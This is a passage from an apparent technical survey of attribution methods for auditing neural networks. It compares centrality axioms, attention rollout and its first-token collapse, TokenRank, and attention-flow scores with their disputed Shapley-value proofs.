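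For Katz centrality, a broader version of Node Combination that allows dead ends among the later nodes would have the same effect. Wąs and Skibski derive that version from the original, but their derivation adds a node with an edge to itself, which an acyclic graph cannot contain. Neither paper proves uniqueness for acyclic graphs. An auditor can still rely on the theorems' other result, that Katz centrality and PageRank have the properties listed for them.

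### Edge Compensation and the rescaling of a neuron

Edge Compensation matches something neural networks do. Wąs and Skibski do not discuss neural networks, so what follows is an inference from their definitions and not a published result.

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron with incoming weights wᵢ, inputs zᵢ and a constant term β (its bias) has the output

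h = max(0, sum of wᵢ·zᵢ + β)

Dividing every wᵢ and β by a positive number x changes the neuron's output from h to h/x. If its outgoing weights are then multiplied by x, a connection with original weight m still contributes (m·x)·(h/x) = m·h. The network computes the same function, and only this neuron's output has changed.

These are the steps of Edge Compensation, where the neuron's bias corresponds to starting importance and its output corresponds to its score. For a graph that uses the network's coefficients as edge weights, the axiom therefore means that rewriting a neuron in this way should not change the influence of any other node.

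PageRank fails this test. In the worked network, halving the weights into h1 and doubling the weight out of it gives h1 = (a + b)/2 and y = 4·h1 − 2·h2 + h3. The output is still 2b + c. With signs removed, the Katz scores of inputs a, b and c remain 4, 2 and 1, but their backward PageRank scores change from 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Under PageRank, b and c were tied, and now b appears twice as influential as c.

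Weighting each edge by the size of its activation times its coefficient can fix this. The edge from h1 to y then has weight 2 × 2 = 4 before the change and 1 × 4 = 4 after it, and backward PageRank gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 in both cases.

Edge Multiplication, the axiom that PageRank satisfies instead, conflicts with the model's behaviour. It makes sense on the web, because a site's owner could otherwise boost a page just by repeating links. In other settings it can produce absurd results, as Wąs and Skibski show with a network of tennis matches in which edges run from loser to winner. If all the top player's defeats are multiplied by 1,000, that player still ranks first despite now losing more often than anyone else.

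For backward PageRank, the equivalent change is to scale all the weights into one node. If we double the weights into h1, the network in the worked example computes 2a + 4b + c instead of 2b + c, so the true effects of a, b and c change from 0, 2 and 1 to 2, 4 and 1. The backward PageRank scores, with coefficients as edge weights, do not change.

Edge Compensation has limits too. The rescaling is exact for ReLU but not for smooth alternatives such as GELU, whose output does not shrink in proportion to its input. Rescaling is also only one of many ways to rewrite a network without changing its function. For example, we could remove node a from the worked network and compute y = 2b + c directly. Katz centrality with signs removed scores node a at 4 in the original network and 0 in the simplified one.

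### Rival lists of axioms

Boldi and Vigna take a different approach and propose three properties that any centrality ought to have:

- Size: take a clique, in which every node links to every other, and a separate ring. If either one grows large enough while the other stays fixed, its nodes should score higher.
- Density: join a clique and a ring of equal size by a two-way link. The clique's node at the link should score higher than the ring's.
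- Score monotonicity: adding an edge from x to y should raise y's score.

Of the measures surveyed, only harmonic centrality satisfies all three axioms. A node's harmonic centrality is the sum of 1/distance over all the other nodes that can reach it.

Researchers still use this list. *A Centrality Measure Using Magnitude Homology* (2026) checks a new measure against it, and *Properties and Expressivity of Linear Geometric Centralities* (2025) proves that measures whose weights decay exponentially with distance always satisfy the density axiom but never the size axiom. But layered networks contain no rings or cliques of this kind, so neither axiom applies to them.

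Score monotonicity applies to neural networks, but they violate it. Adding an edge from c to y with coefficient −1 would lower the worked network's output from 3 to 2. Harmonic centrality does not help an auditor either, because all three inputs are two edges from y and contribute 1/2 each to y's score.

*Axiomatic Analysis of Medial Centrality Measures* (2021) comes closer to an auditor's problem because it studies graphs with one fixed target, much like a chosen output. One of its axioms requires scores to be additive in the starting weights. Another requires that when two networks are joined at a shared target, the target's score is the sum of its scores in the two networks and all other scores stay the same. Both requirements would suit an attribution method. However, the only measure that satisfies all the axioms, t-betweenness, counts only shortest paths. If we added a direct edge from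 c to y with a coefficient of 0.01, it would become the only shortest path from c to y, and the much stronger path through h3 would no longer count.

### Negative weights

Wąs and Skibski's system requires positive edge weights and non-negative scores, and the proofs depend on this. Node Combination divides by F_u + F_t, which is zero if the two scores are 2 and −2. PageRank divides by D(u), which is zero if a node's two outgoing weights are 2 and −2. The proof also uses the fact that a non-negative score that is additive in the starting importance must be proportional to it, a step that fails if scores can be negative.

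The formulas often still produce numbers when some weights are negative. With its signs restored, the worked network has Katz scores of 2 − 2 = 0 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c. These match the true effects because expanding the equations of any linear network gives one term per path. Backward PageRank is less accurate. The weights into y sum to 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so h1, h2 and h3 receive 2, −2 and 1, and the inputs a, b and c receive −1, 1 and 1.

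If an auditor removes the signs, the axioms apply to the graph, but the irrelevant input gets the highest score. Keeping the signs gives the right answer for Katz centrality in this example, but the characterisation theorem no longer applies.

*Centrality Measures in Networks* (Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi, 2016) offers a more general result that does allow negative edges. It shows that the standard centralities all describe each node's position with a list of numbers, such as how many walks of each length start there, and then combine these numbers in a weighted sum. Three axioms characterise this second step: higher numbers give a higher score (monotonicity), a node's label does not matter (symmetry), and each number contributes separately (additivity). Bloch and colleagues call additivity strong and narrow, and note that researchers had always used it implicitly.

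Their axioms do not specify how to carry out the first step, which determines whether cancellation is counted. Adding up the two-edge paths from a to y gives 0 with signs and 4 without them. A weighted sum satisfies all three axioms in either case.

*The Slashdot Zoo* (2017) also extends standard centralities to negative edges, in a social network where users can mark each other as friends or foes. It tests the resulting measures empirically, by how well they identify trolls, rather than deriving them from axioms. Signed graphs do not appear to have an axiom system comparable to the one for the four feedback centralities.

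### Layered graphs as building blocks for cascades

*A Systematic Framework and Characterization of Influence-Based Network Centrality* (Chen, Teng and Zhang, 2018) includes a theorem about layered graphs. The paper studies cascades, such as a rumour spreading among people. A cascade starts with a set of active nodes. At each step the active nodes may activate others, and the cascade ends when a step produces no new activations. An influence profile lists, for every possible starting set, the probability of each sequence of activations.

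A layered graph, in the narrower sense used here, is one in which every node in a layer points to every node in the next, no edge skips a layer, the edges have no weights, and any remaining nodes are isolated. Activation spreads through such a graph with certainty, one layer per step. The theorem is that these graphs form a basis for all influence profiles, so every profile is a weighted sum of layered graphs in exactly one way. *A Graph-Theoretical Basis of Stochastic-Cascading Network Influence*, a later version from 2020, gives the proof.

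The simplest example has two nodes, u and v, where u activates v with probability 0.3 and v activates u with probability 0.6. The profile is 0.3 times the layered graph u → v plus 0.6 times the layered graph v → u. With three nodes, the basis already has 18 layered graphs.

Chen and colleagues combine this result with two axioms for centralities that score nodes from an influence profile:

- Anonymity: renaming the nodes does not change their scores.
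- Bayesian: if a process follows profile I₁ with probability p and profile I₂ otherwise, each node's score is p times its score in I₁ plus (1 − p) times its score in I₂.

Every profile is a combination of layered graphs, so a centrality that satisfies the Bayesian axiom is completely determined by its scores on layered graphs (including the graph with no edges). Any distance-based centrality, such as harmonic centrality, therefore extends from graphs to cascades in only one way that satisfies both axioms.

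This result does not carry over to neural networks, because nodes in these cascades are either on or off and never switch off once active, while a neuron's output can take many values. A cascade can represent a limited kind of inhibition, such as u activating z unless v is also active at the start. This profile equals the layered graph with u and v in the first layer and z in the second, minus the layered graph v → z. The subtraction removes every case in which v is active at the start. But a cascade cannot represent a component that reduces or erases what an earlier one has already contributed, as h2 does when it subtracts 2 from the 4 that h1 adds to y.

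An auditor could still build a profile from a model's behaviour by treating the inputs that are present as the starting set and recording how often the answer is harmful. Those probabilities would be a payoff function of the kind the Shapley value uses, and the auditor would not use the graph of the model's internal connections to build it.

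## Attention rollout and its bias towards early tokens

Attention rollout sums paths through a transformer, with attention weights as the edge weights. It needs no gradients or extra runs of the model, so it takes less compute than most other ways to score the tokens of a prompt. Abnar and Zuidema designed it because attention weights become hard to interpret in the higher layers. By layer 20, for example, the vector at position 5 contains information from many tokens, so a high attention weight on position 5 is weak evidence that the token at position 5 matters. Rollout addresses this by tracing the weights back to the input tokens.

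### The procedure

The calculation has three steps:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all the heads. Row i of the resulting matrix W contains the weights that position i gives to every position.
2. Mix in the residual connection by computing A = ½W + ½I. The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it represents each position keeping its own vector.
3. Multiply the mixed matrices of all L layers: rollout = A(L) · A(L−1) · … · A(1).

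The row for the last position then gives each input token's score for the next-token prediction. (In a classifier, the row for the position that feeds the classifier takes its place.)

The factor of one half comes from a simplified picture of a layer. If attention only mixed vectors, a layer with a residual connection would compute W × (old vectors) + old vectors, or (W + I) × (old vectors). Each row of W + I sums to 2, and dividing by 2 gives A. This picture leaves out the MLPs and the transformation that each head applies to the vectors before adding them up.

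Take two tokens and two layers, and suppose that position 2 gives position 1 a weight of 0.6 in the first layer and 0.2 in the second. After mixing, these weights are 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that position 1 keeps 0.9 of its own vector in the first layer. Token 1 can then reach position 2 at the top by two paths:

- It stays at position 1 in the first layer and moves in the second: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
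- It moves in the first layer and stays at position 2 in the second: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

Token 1 therefore scores 0.36 and token 2 scores 0.64. The raw attention in the second layer would have given token 1 only 0.2.

Rollout is also a random walk from the output back to the input. The walk starts at the last position in the top layer. At each layer it stays where it is with probability ½, and otherwise it picks a position at random, using the attention weights as probabilities. A token's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends at that token. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) describes this walk as a Markov chain whose transition probabilities change at every step.

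The scores are probabilities, so they are non-negative and sum to 1. They don't depend on which output the auditor asks about, because the calculation never uses a logit. An auditor who wants to know why a model began with "Okay" and not "Sorry" gets the same scores for both words.

### The evidence from 2020

Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer, with six layers of eight heads, to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time. On 2,000 test sentences, they compared each method's ranking of the tokens with the rankings from blank-out and from input gradients. The table shows the average rank correlations:

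| Method | Compared with | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Blank-out | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | Blank-out | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Raw attention | Gradients | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | Gradients | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

In this model's final layer, rollout agrees with blank-out far better than raw attention does (0.71 against 0.29). But raw attention in the first layer agrees with it almost as well as final-layer rollout does, at 0.69.

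The advantage nearly disappeared on a larger pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In the final layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. They used 100 examples, and the correlations varied by about 0.2 between examples. They also gave BERT the sentence "Mary convinced John of ___ love" and compared its preference between "his" and "her" with the weights on the two names. Rollout's weights did not match the model's preference.

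Rollout has had some success with images. Erel and colleagues list results for a standard test in which a method must separate the main object in a photograph from the background. With the image classifier ViT-B/16, rollout labelled 73.5% of pixels correctly and raw attention labelled 67.8%.

None of these models has a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in a model with one, rollout would be biased towards the first tokens, and said users should first correct for how many positions each token can attend to. They did not give a formula for the correction or test one.

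### A comparison on generative models

Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested rollout on models that generate text in *ATMAN*. Their method, AtMan, reduces the attention to one token in every layer and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. To give rollout a rough target, they appended the answer to the prompt and used only the attention from the answer's positions.

The first test used SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear word for word in a given paragraph. A good explanation should highlight the answer in the paragraph. The second test used photographs from OpenImages, where the explanation should highlight the object that the model names. Deiseroth and colleagues used two metrics:

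- Precision is the share of the total score that falls on the correct tokens.
- Recall is the average score of the correct tokens after dividing all scores by the highest one.

| Method | SQuAD precision | SQuAD recall | OpenImages precision | OpenImages recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 23.1 | 53.4 | 43.6 | 1.3 |
| AtMan | 73.7 | 93.4 | 65.5 | 13.7 |

A flat explanation, which gives every token the same score, is a useful baseline. On SQuAD, the average answer has 3.4 tokens and the average paragraph has about 153, so a flat explanation would have a precision of around 2. Rollout does much better. In the photographs, however, the labelled object covers 56% of the image on average, so a flat explanation would have a precision of about 56, while rollout scored only 43.6.

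The very low recall on images means that a few patches received scores far above the rest. Deiseroth and colleagues found that these were the last two patches of the image and suspected that the causal mask was the cause. Removing the last patch improved the results but left that patch without an explanation.

These tests measure whether a method highlights what a person would highlight. But a model could answer a question using what it learned in training, and then the passage containing the answer would be the wrong thing to highlight. AtMan's higher scores therefore don't prove that it identifies causes better, although this doesn't easily explain rollout's poor result on images.

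### Why the first token wins

A prompt of three tokens shows how the causal mask biases rollout. Suppose that every position attends equally to all the positions the mask allows, so that no token is favored. The first position attends only to itself, the second gives a weight of ½ to each of two positions, and the third gives ⅓ to each of three.

Without residual connections, the last position's shares after one layer are ⅓ each. In the second layer, the last position again takes a third from each position, but those positions now hold mixtures:

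- The first position still holds only token 1, and contributes ⅓ to it.
- The second position holds half of token 1, and contributes ⅓ × ½ = 1/6.
- The third position holds a third of token 1, and contributes ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9.

Token 1's share is now 11/18, or 61%, and after three layers it is 85/108, or 79%. A random walk that reaches the first position can never leave it. More paths also lead there. With three layers, six paths connect the last position to token 1, three to token 2 and one to token 3.

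The residual connection slows this process down. In the table below, each cell gives the percentages for tokens 1, 2 and 3. The middle column uses Abnar and Zuidema's half-and-half mix, and the right-hand column gives attention a weight of only one tenth:

| Layers | Attention only | Half attention | One-tenth attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 17, 17, 67 | 3, 3, 93 |
| 2 | 61, 28, 11 | 32, 24, 44 | 7, 6, 87 |
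| 3 | 79, 18, 4 | 45, 25, 30 | 10, 9, 81 |
| 12 | 100, 0, 0 | 94, 5, 1 | 36, 21, 44 |

With the half-and-half mix, influence is spread fairly evenly across the tokens after three layers, but token 1 has 94% of it after 12 layers and more than 99.9% after 32. An auditor who ran standard rollout on a 32-layer model with attention like this would conclude that the first token explained almost everything, regardless of the prompt.

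If each layer added the plain attention average to the old vectors, and the two were equally strong, the last vector would indeed consist almost entirely of token 1. The multiplication is correct for the graph, but the weight of ½ may not match how strongly attention changes the vectors in a real model. The right-hand column shows how much the result depends on this weight.

### The collapse theorem

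Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this collapse does not require uniform attention. Under a causal mask, as the number of layers grows, the first token's share approaches 1 at every position. For any later token j, the share after t + 1 layers is at most

C · (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks exponentially with depth, and it shrinks faster for later tokens.

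The theorem applies to a simplified transformer with one head per layer and no residual connections, MLPs or positional encoding. It also assumes that the matrices used to compute attention scores stay below a fixed size in every layer, and that the product of the matrices that transform the vectors stays bounded.

The proof relies on the fact that softmax, the function that converts attention scores into weights, never gives a weight of exactly zero to a position that the mask allows. Since the assumptions keep the vectors and matrices bounded, the attention scores are also bounded, and every allowed weight is at least some fixed ε > 0. Each layer therefore moves at least a fraction ε of the share held by token j and all later tokens to each of the j − 1 earlier positions, and the causal mask prevents any of it from coming back.

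Other masks lead to similar results. If each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, influence still concentrates on the first token, but more slowly. If the first K tokens can all attend to one another, influence concentrates on those K tokens, and each keeps a share. Wu and colleagues connect this to attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Earlier experiments found sinks at these same positions.

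Many models also make attention favour nearby tokens. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty of m from the attention score for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that this penalty counteracts the mask's bias towards early tokens. After t layers, the most influential token is roughly t/(eᵐ − 1) positions back. With m = 0.8, the value in their experiments, that is about 8 positions after 10 layers and 24 after 30. If the prompt is shorter than that, the first token is the most influential.

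Some of rollout's bias towards early tokens reflects a real bias in the network, so a high score for an early token isn't necessarily an artefact. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find the item in a list that matched a query and report its label. The position of the matching item was random during training. After swapping the positions of the right and wrong items, they found that the networks were more accurate when the right item was near the start, and that adding layers increased the difference.

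But the theorem predicts a complete collapse, which large trained models don't show. It also can't explain the peaks that Deiseroth and colleagues saw at the last image patches, because it predicts a bias towards early tokens.

### Measuring the residual connection

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace the fixed half with a weight λ measured separately in each layer:

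A = (1 − λ)I + λW

To find λ, they compare the vectors x that enter the attention part of a layer with the output a that attention adds to them:

λ = (‖x + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x + a‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length, taken over all positions at once. The formula is a Shapley value with two players, x and a, whose payoff is the length of their sum. The attention output a contributes ‖a‖ if it is added first and ‖x + a‖ − ‖x‖ if it is added second, and λ is the average of these two contributions divided by ‖x + a‖.

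Suppose x has length 10 and a has length 2. If they point the same way, their sum has length 12 and λ is 4/24, or about 0.17. If they are at right angles, λ is about 0.11. If they point in opposite directions, the sum has length 8 and λ is 0, even though attention has shortened the vector by a fifth.

With these weights, the causal mask shifts the scores towards early tokens as layers accumulate, while a stronger residual connection and a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens keep them near the end of the prompt. The result is often a U shape, with high scores at both ends and low scores in the middle, as in the bottom right cell of the table above. It is not guaranteed, though, and Herasimchyk and colleagues give a small example in which the middle token scores highest. Language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt. Herasimchyk and colleagues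 suggest that the U shape may be part of the reason, but they do not test that link directly.

Their main theorem replaces the inevitable collapse with two possibilities. It keeps the earlier bound on the matrices that produce attention scores, limits how much the vectors can grow, and assumes that positional penalties have a bounded range. The outcome then depends on the sum of λ over all layers:

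- If the sum stays finite however many layers there are, every token keeps a positive share at its own position, so there is no collapse onto the first token.
- If the sum grows without limit, the first token's share approaches 1.

For example, weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, which prevents a collapse. Weights of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so rollout still collapses onto the first token. The same happens with any fixed positive weight, including Abnar and Zuidema's ½. Adding a residual connection to rollout is therefore not enough to prevent the collapse in a very deep model. However, no real model has infinitely many layers, and the theorem does not show which case the measured weights would fall into as a model got deeper.

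### A close match to average profiles

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their version on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using text from three sources. For each of the 30 combinations, they computed how influence was spread over the positions of a 256-token prompt and compared this profile with one measured from gradients, averaged over many prompts.

The comparison used the Wasserstein distance. It measures how far the scores would have to move along the prompt, on average, to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length:

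| Version of rollout | Mean distance over 30 settings |
|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.62 |
| Fixed half | 0.60 |
| Measured weight in each layer | 0.09 |

The fixed half barely helps, as the theorem would suggest for models with 28 to 80 layers. In a smaller check that used blank-out instead of gradients, the mean distances were 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. The two measured profiles were 0.06 apart, so the new version is close to the limit of what this comparison can detect.

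The gain was less consistent when prompts were longer. At 2,048 tokens, replacing the fixed half with measured weights reduced the distance from 0.15 to 0.14 for bloom-7b1 and from 0.74 to 0.06 for qwen2.5-32b, the model that improved most.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also made the attention output in every layer of six models 20% weaker or stronger, and predicted in advance whether this would move influence towards the start or the end of the prompt. All 24 predictions were correct, although four of the measured changes were too small to rule out chance. This is good evidence that the theory at least partly describes how the models work.

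None of this validates rollout as an explanation of a single decision. For the models that use ALiBi, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed the content from the attention scores, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. For the other models, they averaged the attention patterns over the whole corpus. Both methods give one profile per model and corpus, so the token at position 40 gets the same score whether it is "bomb" or "the". They say they are studying position bias, not attribution for particular inputs.

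A method can match the average influence profile and still be wrong on every prompt. Suppose that only the first token matters in half of all two-token prompts, and only the second matters in the other half. The average profile then gives each token 50%. A method that always assigns 50% to each token has a distance of 0 from this average, but it misplaces half the influence in every prompt.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, object that rollout does not measure what each position contributes to the prediction. They used layer conductance, which is related to integrated gradients and measures how much of the prediction passes through each position at each layer. For four models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, they slid a ten-word window along eight texts so that the same words appeared at every position. The share of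 the last two positions rose with each layer, from about 0.3–0.4 in the early layers to nearly 1 in the last. The share of the first two positions peaked early and then fell.

This is compatible with rollout, in which early tokens gain weight as layers accumulate, because the two trends describe different things. Layer conductance measures which positions carry information towards the output at each layer. In the last layer, this must be the last position, because the model makes its prediction there. The random walk behind rollout likewise starts at the last position in the top layer and drifts towards the start of the sequence as it moves down.

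The disagreement is about how far rollout shifts weight towards early tokens. In the early layers of Llama-3-8B and GPT-Neo, the first two of the ten positions had a little over a quarter of the total. If attention were uniform, fixed-half rollout through 32 layers would put nearly all the weight on the first token.

Rahimi and colleagues also found that the profiles hardly changed when they scrambled the words, with correlations above 0.99. This supports the idea that average profiles reflect the model's structure more than the text. But content words such as nouns and verbs had relatively more influence near the start of the window, while words such as "the" and "of" had relatively more near the end, a difference that a profile based only on position cannot show.

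### Weighting attention by the vectors it moves

Measuring λ corrects the balance between attention and the residual connection, but not how the attention weights divide credit among tokens, so a token with a high weight and a near-zero transformed vector still gets too much credit.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes multiplying each attention weight by the length of the transformed vector. Suppose the last position gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and two others 0.1 each, but the first token's transformed vector has length 0.1 and the others' have length 1. The contributions are 0.08, 0.1 and 0.1, so the first token's share falls from 80% to 29%. Since early tokens often have high attention weights and short transformed vectors, this correction has the most effect on the tokens that rollout favours most.

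However, lengths ignore direction, so two vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions each get full credit even though they add up to zero. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) account for more of the layer. Their method, ALTI, scores how much each token contributes to the result of the whole attention block, including all the heads, the residual connection and the rescaling of vectors, and then combines the layers into one score per input token. They report that it gave more faithful explanations than gradient-based methods. For some of their models, Herasimchyk and colleagues use a score of this type, the proximity rule described earlier for *Information Flow Routes*, which gives a vector more credit the closer it lies to the total.

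In the earlier worked network, inputs a, b and c have true effects of 0, 2 and 1, but multiplying unsigned shares along the paths gave them scores of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The proximity rule gives the path from a through h2 a weight of zero, and all three scores become 1/3. Input a no longer ranks above the others, but it still gets credit despite having no effect, because the rule removed the path that would have cancelled its other path.

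*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) extends the analysis further to include the MLP. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector (the transformed vector that attention passes on) to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes at each position. This small ablation inside one layer captures interactions that a formula based on attention weights and vector lengths would miss.

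All these corrections improve the edge weights, but none of them adds edges to the graph. Under a causal mask, the first position still has no edge to any other position, so a walk that reaches it stays there. If the weight on attention is fixed and every corrected weight remains above some minimum, rollout still assigns nearly all the influence to the first token in a deep enough model. The proximity rule can set weights to exactly zero, in which case the collapse theorems no longer apply and the result depends on the model.

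### TokenRank

Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of different layers. Erel and colleagues instead apply a single matrix over and over, to find out which tokens matter most within one head. They treat the head's attention weights as a random walk among the tokens and calculate how much time the walk spends at each token in the long run. The resulting scores, which they call TokenRank, form a vector v that one more step does not change:

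v = vW

Mixing in half the identity matrix doesn't change this vector, because it only makes the walk stay where it is half the time and so take longer to settle. Some matrices have more than one such vector, so Erel and colleagues borrow a technique from PageRank in which the walk jumps to a random token with probability 1 − α.

TokenRank was tested by blocking attention to the highest-scoring tokens in several image models and measuring how quickly classification accuracy fell on 5,000 images. A smaller area under the accuracy curve means that the method was better at identifying important tokens. TokenRank had the smallest area in all four model families, but its margin over the best alternative was small in three of them: 0.26 against 0.27 for ViT, 0.46 against 0.47 for CLIP and 0.44 against 0.45 for DINOv1. The margin was larger for DINOv2, at 0.64 against 0.70. Adding up the attention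 each token receives did nearly as well as TokenRank for ViT.

These image models have no causal mask. In a head with a causal mask, the walk eventually reaches the first token and stays there, so without the random jumps TokenRank gives the first token a score of 1 and every other token 0. The jumps reduce this bias but don't remove it. With α = 0.85, the scores for the three-token example with uniform attention are 81%, 12% and 7%.

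TokenRank also has no target, and it describes one head at a time, so it can't connect a token to a harmful answer. It may be more useful for engineering. Kim and Park (2026) use a related score in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* to decide which tokens a language model can drop from memory during long tasks. Their walk jumps mostly to recent tokens, and they multiply the result by the length of each token's value vector.

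## Maximum-flow attribution and its claim to be a Shapley value

Attention flow is Abnar and Zuidema's alternative to rollout. It uses the same graph, with the residual connection mixed in, but treats each attention weight as a capacity, the most flow that an edge can carry. A token's score is the maximum flow from it to the chosen output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claimed that these scores are Shapley values, which would mean the scores satisfy all four Shapley axioms. Their proof has a gap. Later papers offer ways to close it, but none connects the axioms to the model's output.

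### Attention weights as capacities

A flow assigns an amount to every edge and follows two rules:

- No edge carries more than its capacity.
- At every node between the source and the output, the amount coming in equals the amount going out.

A path's strength is the smallest edge weight along it, because that edge limits how much flow the path can carry. Paths that share an edge also share its capacity, so we can't always add their strengths.

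In the earlier two-token example, two paths connect token 1 to the output, one with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with weights 0.3 and 0.9. The paths share no edge, so token 1's flow is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, compared with a rollout score of 0.36. Token 2's flow is 0.8, compared with 0.64. The flows sum to more than 1 because each token's flow is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every edge available.

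Attention flow depends much less on depth than rollout does. In the earlier example of three tokens with uniform attention and the half-and-half mix, token 3 can reach the output only by staying at position 3, along edges of weight 2/3. Rollout multiplies these weights, so token 3's score shrinks towards zero as layers are added, but its flow is 2/3 at any depth. After 12 layers, rollout gives token 1 a share of 94%, while the three tokens' flows are 1, 5/6 and 2/3, or 40%, 33% and 27% of the total.

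The first token still scores highest, and in real models its lead can be large. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to models with a causal mask and found that in GPT-2 and the chat model DialogPT, the first token contributed most regardless of the input. The paper also proposed a correction intended to give all tokens the same score if all attention weights were equal. For token m and predicted position n, it divides the flow by 1 + (N − (n − m)) − m, where N is the number of tokens. But m cancels out, leaving N − n + 1, which is the same for every token and so can't change their ranking.

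In the 2020 experiments on the verb model, attention flow's final-layer correlation with blank-out was 0.70, compared with 0.71 for rollout, and its correlation with gradients was 0.61, compared with 0.54 for rollout. For DistilBERT, the final-layer correlation with gradients was 0.14 for attention flow and 0.13 for rollout.

With d layers and n tokens, computing a maximum flow takes time proportional to d²n⁴, compared with dn² for rollout. Making a prompt ten times longer multiplies the time by 10,000 rather than 100. *FlowPrune* reduces the time by removing minor edges and whole layers before running the algorithm. On the language model LLaMA and the image-and-text model LLaVA, its scores agreed closely with those from the full graph.

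### The proof for players in one layer

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proof takes the nodes of a single layer, such as the input tokens, as the players:

1. Run a maximum-flow algorithm once on the whole graph. Each player now has a fixed outflow.
2. Let the payoff v(S) be the flow that remains when only the players in coalition S may pass it on.
3. Players in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one removes its own outflow and leaves the others' unchanged.
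4. Each player therefore adds the same amount to every coalition, and its average contribution over all orders is its outflow.

The players must come from one layer because the same unit of flow can pass through nodes in several layers. Counting it at each node would make the scores sum to more than the total flow, which would violate efficiency.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also offer proofs that three other kinds of score are not Shapley values. For raw attention weights, they argue that efficiency requires the payoff to be the total attention weight, so each player's value must be the attention it receives. But the weights a player gives out always sum to 1, so adding a player raises the payoff by 1 however much attention it receives, and every player would have to score 1. They say a simple extension of this argument rules out rollout.

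For leave-one-out scores, they split the Shapley value into two parts. The first comes from the 1/n of orders in which player i joins last, where the player's contribution is its leave-one-out score. The second comes from all the other orders. They conclude that if the second part isn't zero, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score cannot be equal.

These negative results are too strong, because any list of numbers is the Shapley value of some game. If a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers, each player adds its own number whenever it joins. This works for attention weights and rollout scores as well as flows. The leave-one-out argument fails on the same kind of game. If two players each add 1 whenever they join, both have a leave-one-out score of 1 and a Shapley value of 1, even though the second part of the sum isn't zero. An auditor who reads that a score is a Shapley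 value therefore needs to ask what the payoff is.

### Competition for capacity

Metzger and colleagues object to the third step of the flow proof because tokens in the same layer can share limited capacity later in the network, even if no edge joins them. In their example, a node attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, but the only edge leading onward from that node has a capacity of 0.5. Either token alone can deliver 0.5, and both together can deliver no more, so whichever token joins the coalition second adds nothing.

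The Shapley value would give each token 0.25. A maximum-flow algorithm could instead send the whole 0.5 through the first token, so the two tokens would score 0.5 and 0. This would violate symmetry because the tokens are interchangeable.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky could reply that they compute the flow only once, so their coalitions never compete, but the scores then depend on which maximum flow the algorithm returns. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) repeated the calculation with the source and target swapped. The total flow was the same, but the token scores differed for every sentence they tried. They conclude that the 2021 method does not define its scores properly.

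When all the tokens send flow to a single output position, rollout's scores always describe a maximum flow, usually one of many. The weights into each node sum to 1, so the total flow cannot exceed 1. Rollout reaches this limit because it distributes exactly 1 among the tokens, and it never sends more along an edge than the edge's weight.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their payoff doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, but they say that it reflects the model's confidence. It can't do so with a single output position, because the total is then always 1, whether the model is certain of its answer or close to guessing.

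Flow betweenness, a measure from network science, has the same ambiguity. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025) defines a node's flow betweenness as the sum, over all pairs of nodes, of the share of the maximum flow that passes through that node. *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks* explains that Freeman and colleagues, who proposed the measure in 1991, used the largest amount that the node carries in any maximum flow. For an input token, this amount equals the flow it could send if it were the only source, because the other tokens can always fill the remaining capacity without reducing the amount it sends.

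*Paths and flows for centrality measures in networks* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2020) proves that the smallest amount that a maximum flow can send through a single node equals the fall in the maximum flow when we remove that node. (The equality can fail for groups of two or more nodes.) A token's share of a joint flow therefore lies between its leave-one-out score on the graph and its separate flow.

### Two repairs

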